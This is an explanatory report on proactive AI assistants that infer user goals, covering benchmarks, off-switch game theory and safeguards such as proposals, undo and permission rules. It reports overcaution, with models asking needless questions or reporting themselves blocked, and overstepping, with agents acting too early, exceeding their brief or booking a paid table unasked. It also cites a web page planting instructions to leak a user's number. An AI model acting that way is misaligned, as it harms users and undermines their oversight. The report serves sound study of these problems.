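A more careful assistant would treat a dismissal as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to Maya wanting the invitation sent, and she dismisses the proposal. If she normally dismisses 40% of wanted proposals and 90% of unwanted ones, the probability falls to 0.40. If she is concentrating on her report and would dismiss 80% of wanted proposals and 95% of unwanted ones, it falls only to 0.56. An assistant that watches the screen can often use what it shows to choose which rates to apply.

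Misreading a dismissal can also corrupt the assistant's memory. Coco instructs the model to treat the corrected answer as authoritative, and the rewritten description may go into long-term storage. If Maya closes an offer because she is in a hurry, Coco's long-term memory may then record that she was managing fine.

Acceptance is ambiguous too. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) readily accepted AI text that they only loosely agreed with, perhaps because accepting took the least effort. One rejected a suggestion, saying "this suggestion is fine, but I'd rather articulate in my own way". An assistant learning from these reactions would overvalue some suggestions and undervalue others.

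Inferences from behaviour can also be wrong when no offer is involved. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) asked 393 users of Meta's services to check the interests its software had inferred from their activity. Users rated about 88.5% as accurate and rejected roughly one in nine, although the software had already checked its inferences against each person's own history. Meta's system gives a user's correction precedence over later inferences, so a few more views of the same topic can't undo it.

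Some people also steer their recommendations on purpose. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) identified nine ways they did this without using the official feedback buttons. Others react mainly to the interface, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small changes to it can noticeably alter this kind of feedback. If Coco's pop-up stayed on the screen longer, more people might click it, and Coco would infer that they wanted more help.

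Letting users close an offer with either "not now" or "not this" would remove much of the ambiguity in a refusal with one click, and would show the assistant when to try again later. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) suggests that postponing work can keep a busy user from declining help. When the work was equally good, its participants preferred the agent that respected the user's wishes about intervention in 88.3% of comparisons.

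### When the user changes their mind

The better an assistant has learned a preference, the less likely it is to check whether the preference still holds, so it may act on an outdated one. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) calls this being "confidently wrong". Asking before acting doesn't help, because the assistant sees nothing to ask about. The paper proves that without corrections after its actions, an assistant's expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If the user corrects the first mistake after each change in preference, mistakes grow only with the number of changes.

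Suppose Maya gets 50 requests for Friday meetings and stops wanting them after the 25th request. An assistant she never corrects will be wrong about the remaining 25, while one she corrects after its first mistake will be wrong only once. This assumes that she notices the mistake and that her correction reveals what she wanted. Correction also can't help if the assistant still believes she doesn't want offers of help when she now does, because it then does nothing she could correct.

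Current models also tend to keep using an old preference after the user has cast doubt on it. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the example of a user who prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and eventually says she enjoys something sweet. They tested eight models on simulated conversations like this:

| State of the preference | Suitable reply when writing freely | Suitable reply when choosing from four |
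|---|---|---|
| Settled | 83% | 90% |
| Uncertain | 37% | 82% |
| Revised | 48% | 84% |

Two of the four replies were suitable in each case, so guessing would score 50% in the last column. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, but on their own they mostly acted on the old preference. When a preference was uncertain, people chose replies that asked, checked or kept options open 82% of the time. Prompting didn't close the gap, but training the models on people's choices helped.

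Better storage alone is not enough for an assistant to learn a user's wishes. In a case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a user had stopped eating pork, but one memory system kept retrieving old orders for pork-trotter hotpot and missed the update.

### Predicting the next action

An assistant can get feedback without making offers by predicting what the user will do next and checking the prediction against what the user does. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a system called LongNAP this way in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. This method avoids the apple-tasting problem because the user's next action appears on the screen whether or not the assistant makes an offer.

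In the study, a model turned a month of phone screenshots from 20 people into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. LongNAP reads the last 16 actions, writes down what might come next, and uses that text to search its earlier reasoning about the same person. It then revises its reasoning and predicts the next eight actions, which cover about two minutes of phone use. Another model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the person did.

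When trained on one person, LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. Its predictions were broadly right, scoring 0.5 or higher, in 17.1% of all cases and about 26% of the cases where it was most confident. Average scores for each person ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, which may be partly because some behaviour is unpredictable no matter how much data is available. The system used a small model, so larger ones may do better, but these figures are far too low for an assistant to act on the predictions unasked.

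Even a perfect prediction would describe what people do, which may differ from what they want. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has snoozed an alarm three times will probably snooze it again, but may not want software to do it for them.

### The price of more context

Personal history improves these systems. When Shao and colleagues removed the accumulated context from Coco's Observer, its F1 score with rewritten instructions fell from 0.48 to 0.39. But the record that helps an assistant infer what Maya wants also contains her bank details, health information and opinion of her manager.

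GUM's privacy filter checks each observation before the system stores it. A language model looks up what GUM has already recorded about the user's sharing habits. It then answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what kind of information it is, whom it is about, who would receive it, and whether it should go to the system. If a professor who discusses money only with his spouse types in a banking password, the filter should block the observation. The method follows philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that privacy depends on whether information is shared in ways that fit the setting it came from.

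In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements, just under 4%, as violating their privacy. At that rate, an assistant that wrote a thousand such statements about Maya would store about 39 that she objected to. The figure doesn't show how much harmless information the filter blocked. Two of the seven flags came from a participant who was surprised that the system named friends. Those friends hadn't consented, and the filter accounts only for the user's expectations.

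The filter also relies on a guess about the user's wishes, and that guess can be wrong. In the screen study, one participant had viewed and discussed sensitive topics with other people, and the filter treated this as permission to store them. She wanted stricter rules than her behaviour implied, and a way to inspect the filter's decisions.

Processing the data on the user's own device reduces the number of people and companies that could see it. Shaikh and colleagues recommend this for GUM, although in their studies the models ran on the research team's servers. Coco shows that this is now practical, at least with good hardware. On a high-end graphics card, its Observer took an average of 2.8 seconds per decision in one person's real use. Coco also skips screenshots that have barely changed and postpones learning until the computer is idle.

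But Coco's second model, which prepares the help, currently benefits from running in the cloud, so the context it retrieves can still leave the device. Local storage also offers little protection from anyone who controls the computer. An employer who manages an employee's laptop, for example, might be able to read a stored statement such as "is unhappy with their job".

The participants in the screen study became more willing to share as they saw results. One said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher. Another worried at first about what they typed but stopped caring after a day. The two who asked to keep the system suggested ways to give it more data, despite their earlier concerns. Shaikh and colleagues point out that better suggestions can encourage people to share more, which further improves the suggestions.

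Five people who trusted the researchers can't show how common this is, but it is still a reason not to treat growing willingness to share as proof that the privacy risk is acceptable. Users see a better suggestion immediately, but they may not learn of a leak until much later, if at all. Asking may also be an easier way for an assistant to learn some of what it doesn't know. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* recommends that assistants adapt gradually and give people easy ways to correct them, and several of Coco's participants wanted to see and have more say in what it had learned. If Maya could add "tell my manager before moving a budget review" to Coco's list of rules, Coco wouldn't need to read another year of her email to learn that.

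## How well do current assistants infer goals in tests?

Shao and colleagues' tests of Coco mostly measured whether its offers came when the user wanted help. Maya needs more than good timing from an assistant, and a full test would have to answer five questions:

- **Was the goal right?** If Maya hasn't decided about Friday, the assistant should recognise that.
- **Was the moment right?** A good proposal can arrive before she has read Tom's email, or after she has answered it.
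- **Did she accept?** She may refuse a correct guess or click through a wrong one.
- **Did the task get done?** The assistant may propose Friday at ten and then book Saturday.
- **What did it wrongly leave undone?** Tom may wait all week for an answer because the assistant stayed silent.

An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on others. For example, one that constantly offers help misses almost no chance to be useful, so a test also needs moments when the assistant should stay silent. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) compares phone assistants at such moments. When the user needed no suggestion, one model made one 64% of the time, while another with the same training data did so 13% of the time.

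### A simulated user who has to open the email

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced PARE-Bench, a set of 143 tasks on a simulated phone. GPT-5-mini plays the user, and another language model is the assistant. The user has to move from screen to screen as a person would, so sending an email means opening the app, starting a message and filling in the recipients. The assistant can read every app directly. When an email arrives, the user sees a shortened notification, while the assistant gets the full text.

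The user and the assistant take turns, starting with the user, for up to ten turns. On its turn, the assistant can look things up, and then it either waits or makes a proposal. It can change something only after the user accepts. In one task, an email sets a limit on the user's rent. The assistant checks the user's saved flats, finds several over the limit, and proposes removing them.

The results below are averages over four runs, with models from 2025 or earlier.

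| Assistant | Tasks completed | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

The acceptance rates of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 differ by only eight points, but GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals. In 100 turns, a user would get about 3 proposals from Claude that they didn't accept, and about 8 from GPT-5.

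The last three models are small enough to run on a phone, which would keep the user's data on the device. Qwen 3 4B had nearly two thirds of its proposals accepted but completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Nathani and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble carrying out a task than inferring the goal. They suggest using a small model to watch and a larger one to carry out the task after the user accepts, but they didn't test that combination.

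### Once in four runs, or every time

Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 60.8% of the 143 tasks in at least one of the four runs, but only 18.2% in all four.

If every task had the same 42% chance in each run, Claude would have completed 89% of them at least once and 3% every time. The actual figures are much closer together, so the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty. A user could rely on Claude for the 26 tasks it completed every time, but would first have to find out which ones they are. The 61 tasks it completed only some of the time are more of a problem, because an assistant that handled a request last week may fail at it today. Some of this variation probably comes from the simulated user, which can also behave differently from run to run.

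Smaller models were even less consistent. Llama 3.2 3B completed 23.8% of the tasks at least once and 1.4% every time.

### Proposals that come too early

The simulated user could also leave a proposal open and look for more information, for example by reading the email it was about. Nathani and colleagues treat this as a sign that the proposal came too early. It happened with 17.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, 23.4% of GPT-5's and 74.7% of Gemma's.

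About two thirds of the Claude proposals that the user left open in this way were still open when the simulation ended, though a real user could have come back to them later. The user rejected only 7.8% of Claude's proposals outright and 7.4% of GPT-5's. So the difference between their acceptance rates has more to do with timing and the ten-turn limit than with wrong guesses.

Human judges found the same tendency in newer models. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. Each model saw a series of events in the life of an invented person, could search that person's files and records, and then gave one response or none. After seeing a calendar entry for a trip, for example, a model might check whether the person has the supplies they need and who may authorise a purchase. What it finds could justify a reminder without giving it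 permission to buy anything.

The annotators accepted a response if it was well founded, useful and well timed, and didn't go too far. They also accepted silence where it was appropriate. The table shows five of the ten models, and each figure is a share of that model's 800 responses.

| Model | Acceptable | Did nothing | Did nothing, wrongly | Too early | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
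| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 55.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% |

Of the responses that the annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far. The two models that did nothing most often performed best, apparently because they avoided many of these errors. They also sometimes did nothing when they should have acted, as in roughly a quarter of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent. Qwen 3.8 27B never made this mistake, but only because it almost always responded.

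Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators were judging on behalf of fictional people. Maya might find a reminder premature even if an annotator found it helpful.

### Finding the work in a simulated office

In tests on synthetic group chats, *ProEvent* (2026) found that parallel conversations and irrelevant messages made it harder for models to keep track of a user's plans. In PARE-Bench, extra notifications lowered the success rates of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 but had little effect on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's.

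*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind, run in November 2026. The researchers simulated six months at a company and tested 17 models on 120 tasks that employees owed to colleagues. The assistant reads one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files and lists the tasks it finds. It then carries out each listed task that matches one of the 120, and a program checks the result, such as whether an email reached the right person.

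| Model | Genuine tasks found | Precision of the list | Score on the tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94% | 61% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The strongest models found nearly all the tasks and lost most of their points while carrying them out. But the scoring affects some of these results. In each run, Grok 4.7 treated about 68 requests as open although the employee had already answered them. It still came fourth, because the test never carries out a task that doesn't match a genuine one. In a real office, some of the people who sent those requests might have received a second answer.

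GPT-6.1 Sol found the most tasks but came seventh, mainly because it ended 41% of its attempts by asking a question or reporting that it was blocked. In this test, the assistant has permission for everything and nobody answers its questions, so asking only loses points.

In one case, an employee received two instructions from the same person on the same day. An email said to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date. A chat message said to send the unsent invoices that were past their due date. GPT-6 Luna took these for conflicting rules, asked which one applied, and sent nothing. The designers had intended two separate tasks, so it scored zero on both. A careful colleague might have asked the same question before sending invoices to customers. GPT-6.1 Sol's questions were harder to defend. It asked for more material every time it had to summarise a list of risks,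 while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the summary correctly every time.

The test also assumes that an employee wants to do whatever a colleague has properly asked them to do. This is reasonable for a report due on Friday. But with Tom's email, the assistant is supposed to work out whether Maya wants to move the review at all, and the assumption would answer that in advance.

### Goals that people wrote down themselves

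Act2Intention, Yan and colleagues' phone benchmark, avoids that problem because its 90 participants stated their own goals. The training data also includes goals generated by a language model, but all the test data comes from the participants. The recordings date from March and April 2024, and the language models tested are about as old.

The system first divides a user's actions into goals and describes each one. It then predicts the next goal from up to 50 earlier ones, the time and a profile of the user. It would show the predicted goal when the phone wakes up and carry it out if the user accepts.

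After training, the best model picked the right kind of goal from about 120 kinds in 54.2% of cases. This fell to 43.6% for ten people whose data wasn't in the training set. Adding a profile of the person helped the model predict the kind of goal but made little difference to how well it predicted the details. For Maya, such a system might predict that she will do something with her calendar, but not that she will keep Thursday.

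When the system had to predict the participant's goal and then act on it, it completed the intended task in 22.7% of cases. When the researchers supplied the actual goal, this rose to 47.6%. So wrong or vague predictions caused it to fail at about half of the tasks it could otherwise have completed, and it failed at most tasks even when given the goal.

Yan and colleagues also tried withholding predictions that a language model considered doubtful. For every 100 predictions, their results work out as follows:

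| Predictions shown | Number shown | Completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 23 | 77 |
| Confidence of at least 0.60 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Confidence of at least 0.80 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

The lower threshold removed nearly two thirds of the failures and about half of the successes. Even when confidence was at least 0.80, most attempts failed, though some of those failures came from errors in carrying out the task rather than in guessing the user's goal. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper names one model for this comparison, but the starting figure of 22.7% matches its result for a different model.

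The benchmark doesn't label good and bad moments for suggestions, and nobody asked users whether they would have welcomed them. The manufacturer also rewrote each person's statement as a short, task-like description, which may have removed some of the hesitation in the original.

### Moments when people turned to an AI

*Proactive Agent* (2024) introduced ProactiveBench, an early benchmark for assistants that use language models. The researchers recorded people coding, writing and going about daily life, then had a language model generate more events in the same style. The benchmark contains 6,790 events, and the best model reached an F1 of 66.5%. The events are text descriptions, so the assistant can't open an app or change anything.

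Researchers often rely on generated data because real records are hard to get. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) cites privacy concerns and the work of labelling long-term personal data. *ProAgentBench* (February 2026) instead uses more than 500 hours of recordings from volunteers' computers, mostly those of students. Volunteers could delete anything before the researchers saw it, so sensitive activities are probably underrepresented.

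The benchmark counts a moment as one of need if the person turned to an AI tool, and tests whether a model can tell these moments from similar ones when the person didn't. Given only instructions and the last five minutes of activity, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. The scores imply that half of the test moments were moments of need, so always offering help would be right 50% of the time and have an F1 of 66.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 was barely better, at 69.5%. OSWorld-Persona had the same weakness, since an assistant that always offered help scored almost as well as Coco.

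GPT-4o-mini offered help almost every time. It recognised 96.2% of the moments of need, but only 52.7% of its offers came at such moments. DeepSeek-V3.2 was more selective, with 60.8% of its offers coming at moments of need, but it would still have interrupted at about half of the moments when the person didn't turn to an AI. In the full recordings, only about a quarter of events involved an AI tool. At that rate, roughly a third of DeepSeek-V3.2's offers would come at a moment of need, if ordinary moments are as hard to tell apart as those in the test. They may be easier, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult moments for the test.

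Guessing what the person wanted was harder. From the same information, no model identified the right kind of request more than 39% of the time. Adding an organised record of the person's past behaviour raised the overall figure from 31% to 40%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026. The comparison of training data is probably less dated. Training on 741 real examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on timing from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it to only 62.1%.

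Asking an AI for help is an imperfect sign that someone wants a proactive assistant. People may want help but not ask for it, or they may like choosing when to ask.

### How simulated users differ from people

*ProAgentBench* also tested whether a language model would ask for help at the times people do. People asked in bursts separated by long gaps, and the standard deviation of the time between requests was about 8.4 times the average. When a language model decided at the same points in the recordings whether to ask, its requests were spread far more evenly, with a standard deviation only 1.4 times the average. An assistant that learned its timing from the model's requests might wait too long during a burst and interrupt too often between bursts.

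PARE-Bench instructs its simulated user to be "extremely strict" and to reject any proposal it isn't sure about. The simulated user also considers every proposal and never gets tired. Smith was less strict and less attentive when checking out a cart with 72 eggs in it. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out fatigue, multitasking and differences in how much people trust software.

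They also repeated 50 of the tasks with other models playing the user. The table shows how two of the assistants did.

| Model playing the user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: accepted | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: completed | Gemini 3 Flash: accepted | Gemini 3 Flash: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 45.5% | 68.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 26.0% | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% | 36.5% | 74.6% | 44.5% |

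Whether Claude or Gemini completed more tasks depended on which model played the user. Claude completed more than Gemini with one model, as many with another, and fewer with the third. The paper's claim that the order of the assistants stays the same whichever model plays the user therefore doesn't hold for completed tasks, although Claude always had the most proposals accepted.

Language models used to evaluate assistants can also miss what matters to people. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, the models' trust ratings mostly followed how well the assistant did the work, and changed little when it went further than the user wanted. In a study with 30 people, trust dropped sharply after the assistant overstepped once, even though the result was correct, and didn't necessarily recover when the assistant went back to respecting their wishes.

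Most simulated users also have a definite goal, because the designers wrote one and need it to check the result. Act2Intention and *ProAgentBench* don't have this problem, but neither lets the assistant talk to the person. No test described here includes someone like Maya, who may not have made up her mind.

### Every mistake counts the same

These benchmarks record failures, but they don't penalize a failure more when the user can't undo it. Suppose that in 100 cases like Maya's, one assistant completes 60 tasks and does nothing in the rest, while another completes 65 but sends five wrong invitations. The second assistant ranks higher if only completed tasks count. With the values used earlier for Maya, where a wanted invitation adds 10 and an unwanted one subtracts up to 20, the first scores 600 and the second could score as low as 550.

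The authorization benchmark, in which agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, counts unwanted actions but gives harmless and disastrous ones equal weight. HALO records whether a response went too far, but not how much harm it would have done. Nathani and colleagues suggest adding a banking app to PARE-Bench, which would show whether assistants become more careful when a mistake is expensive.

### Which results would hold for a real inbox?

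The overall percentages are unlikely to hold outside the tests, because test designers decide how often a user needs help and how clearly the evidence shows it. Every scenario in HALO contains a need, whereas most of Maya's emails require nothing from an assistant, so an overeager assistant would have many more chances to bother her.

The tendency to step in too early or go too far probably carries over. It accounted for most of the rejected responses in all ten areas of life that HALO covers, and older models showed it on recordings of real computer use. The best models of autumn 2026 hold back more, so the problem may shrink.

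Strong models should also be good at spotting messages that plainly ask for something, such as Tom's email, since the office test hid such requests among many other messages. Inferring whether Maya wants to agree is a different problem, and the low scores on Act2Intention are a better indication of how hard it is, even allowing for the age of the models tested.

Reading more before making a proposal is also likely to help. In PARE-Bench, the assistants that read more tended to do better, and HALO's annotators were more likely to accept reminders from assistants that had opened the relevant files. Neither study shows that the reading caused the better results, because stronger models may also read more. But checking whether Maya has already answered Tom takes little effort and would prevent the mistake Grok 4.7 made 68 times per run.

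Accuracy should also drop for new users because, like those ten participants, they are outside the training data. An assistant's guesses in the first weeks therefore deserve less trust than its later ones.

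## What limits the harm when a guess may still be wrong?

An assistant that often guesses wrong can still be useful to Maya if she can stop its mistakes before they take effect. The assistant earlier put the probability that she wants the move at 0.6. If a wanted invitation is worth 1 and an unwanted one is worth −1, sending the invitation without asking her first is worth 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

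If the assistant proposes the invitation instead, and Maya judges the proposal correctly, the invitation goes out only when she wants it. That is worth 0.6, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.1 for her attention.

She may not judge every proposal correctly. If she approves 30% of the wrong ones, proposing is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.38

which is still nearly twice the value of sending the invitation outright. She would have to approve more than three quarters of the wrong proposals before the assistant did better without her. Mistaken refusals matter too. If she also turned down 30% of the proposals she would have wanted, the value would fall to 0.2, and consulting her would gain nothing.

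### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the same choice for a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can bypass the person and act, switch itself off, or announce an action and wait for an answer, which amounts to a proposal. It tries to do what is best for the person but doesn't know U, the value of the action to them. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

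min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is the chance that the action helps times the average benefit when it does. The second is the chance that it hurts times the average harm when it does. For Maya, the smaller term is 0.4, which is 0.6 for a proposal that takes none of her attention minus 0.2 for acting.

The gain is positive whenever the action could either help or hurt, and it shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. It also shrinks as the person's judgement worsens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

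gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π′(U) measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

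The 2016 model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who approves 30% of proposals worth −1 would also refuse 30% of those worth 1, as in the case where consulting Maya gained nothing. The same person, however, would approve only 7% of proposals worth −3. If people behave this way, a veto works best against the worst mistakes, but an approval card may not make the stakes obvious.

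The original game also leaves out the attention it takes for a person to answer. With an attention penalty of 0.1, Maya's assistant should act without proposing once it puts the probability that its guess is right above 0.90. If she approves 30% of wrong proposals, that threshold falls to 0.86, so the assistant would consult a careless user less often. An overconfident assistant would also skip proposals when Maya most needs them. Both problems are reasons to require some approvals through a fixed rule that the assistant's confidence can't override.

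### What a proposal needs to show

Maya's veto also depends on what she knows when she uses it. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. In one example, a user who wants to delete some files knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether its code is old or new. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

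| Operating system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code immediately and waits for approval only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without approval, even when the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information can make it optimal for the assistant to defer even less.

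The problem disappears if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. If the user knew which code the assistant had, they could allow both good combinations and refuse both bad ones, for an average of 2. A card showing Maya the question "Move the budget review to Friday at ten?" is therefore a poor proposal if the assistant has seen that her finance director is away on Friday and doesn't mention it.

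### Designing for mistakes

The simplest safeguard is to let the assistant read but not change anything until the user accepts a proposal, as in PARE-Bench. This safeguard kept Choi's assistant from refunding real revenue, but it also means nothing gets done while the user is busy. Reading can also do harm by itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a web page with instructions for an assistant to put a user's social security number in a web address. Just opening that address could expose the number.

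Drafts let the assistant do more of the work while leaving the last step to the user, as LookOut did with appointments. But Maya still has to review each draft, and mistakes in finished work are easy to miss, as Smith found with his 72 eggs.

A delay before sending gives the user time to cancel. The important difference from a proposal is what happens if Maya doesn't look. Suppose she looks in time half the time, always judges correctly when she does, and spends attention only when she looks:

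| Response | Value if a wrong invitation is worth −1 | Value if it is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose, and do nothing without an answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Count down, then send unless she cancels | 0.35 | −0.05 |

An assistant can show a countdown and then send an invitation unless the user cancels. This is the best option only when sending the invitation without the user noticing would be better than doing nothing. It suits minor actions, and the countdown has to last long enough for someone concentrating on a report to notice it and cancel.

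If the assistant guesses wrong, being able to undo the action limits the harm. When a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, OpenAI recommends archiving them instead, and showing the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. It also prefers actions that the assistant can reverse by itself, and recommends backups and a record of what the assistant did. However, archiving keeps messages the user wanted gone.

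Undo also has a time limit. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents, which took a median of 70 days to discover. Those incidents may be harder to notice than a deleted email, but a bin that empties after 30 days would not help with a mistake discovered that late.

Spending limits cap the loss. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant confirms a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. A limit on each purchase isn't enough, since a $50 limit still allows twenty purchases in a day. Limits also may not cover costs that arise later. Vogel reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, which left Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee.

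An assistant can also earn more freedom for one type of task at a time. With the values above, it should stop asking about a type of request once more than 90% of its guesses are right. If Maya accepts 29 proposals in a row, the assistant can be about 95% confident that it has reached that level, because at 90% accuracy the chance of such a run is less than 5%. If she approves 30% of wrong proposals, it needs 42 acceptances in a row. At four budget reviews a year, even 29 would take more than seven years, and proposals about her lunches should not count towards that total, so in practice the assistant would always have to ask about budget reviews.

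### When users write the rules

A user could set rules in advance instead of approving actions one by one. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study run in August 2026 with 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, covering an inbox, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The stated goals required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

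One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had allowed 8 actions in advance, and participants decided on the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

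| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model screens actions (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when overreach reached the participant | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In Yan's analysis, people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved every action or those in the model-screened group. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the model-screened group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups. Rules led to fewer requests than approving every action, but they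 didn't reliably save time when the time spent writing them was included.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". In this group, 148 cases of overreach went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when the request appeared, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every case of overreach without blocking anything needed that day. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, though they couldn't have known how it would turn out when they set their rules.

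It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Participants who chose "never" didn't see the requests they would have refused, which raises the approval rate among those who did see requests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all the group's overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve each action. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt they had done their checking, but the study didn't include a question about this.

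Some of the approvals were probably sensible, since a user can reasonably accept help they didn't request. One of the seven cases was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which between 84% and 100% of each group approved. Without that case, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, and the groups stay in the same order. Participants also approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but probably not all of them did.

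The participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes and risked none of their own money or data, which may have made them careless. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment ended. In the original sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the gap between using rules and approving every action was 25 points.

In a real product, software would also have to recognise which rule applies to an action. Yan tested a language model that sorted 120 software tools into categories by reading their descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending the doubtful cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but increased unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

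### Do people approve without reading?

If Maya accepts wrong proposals at the first group's approval rate of 40.3%, proposing is worth 0.34. At the third group's rate of 66.8%, it is worth only 0.23, barely more than acting without asking her. These estimates are rough because the study measured overreach, not whether people wanted the actions. Still, they show that a veto can lose most of its value even when the approval screen works as designed. Users may not notice the loss, since participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

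The experiment doesn't confirm the usual explanation for careless approval, which is that people who see too many requests tire and stop considering them. The participants with the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreach, slightly less than the model-screened group, even though they spent about 8 seconds on each decision compared with that group's 12. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation. OpenAI warns that confirming trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything, and the executives who spoke to Axios about Muse had the same worry. Eighteen requests in one short session are probably too few to tire anyone, and the study didn't measure whether participants read them. Months of approving a real assistant's requests could easily have a different effect.

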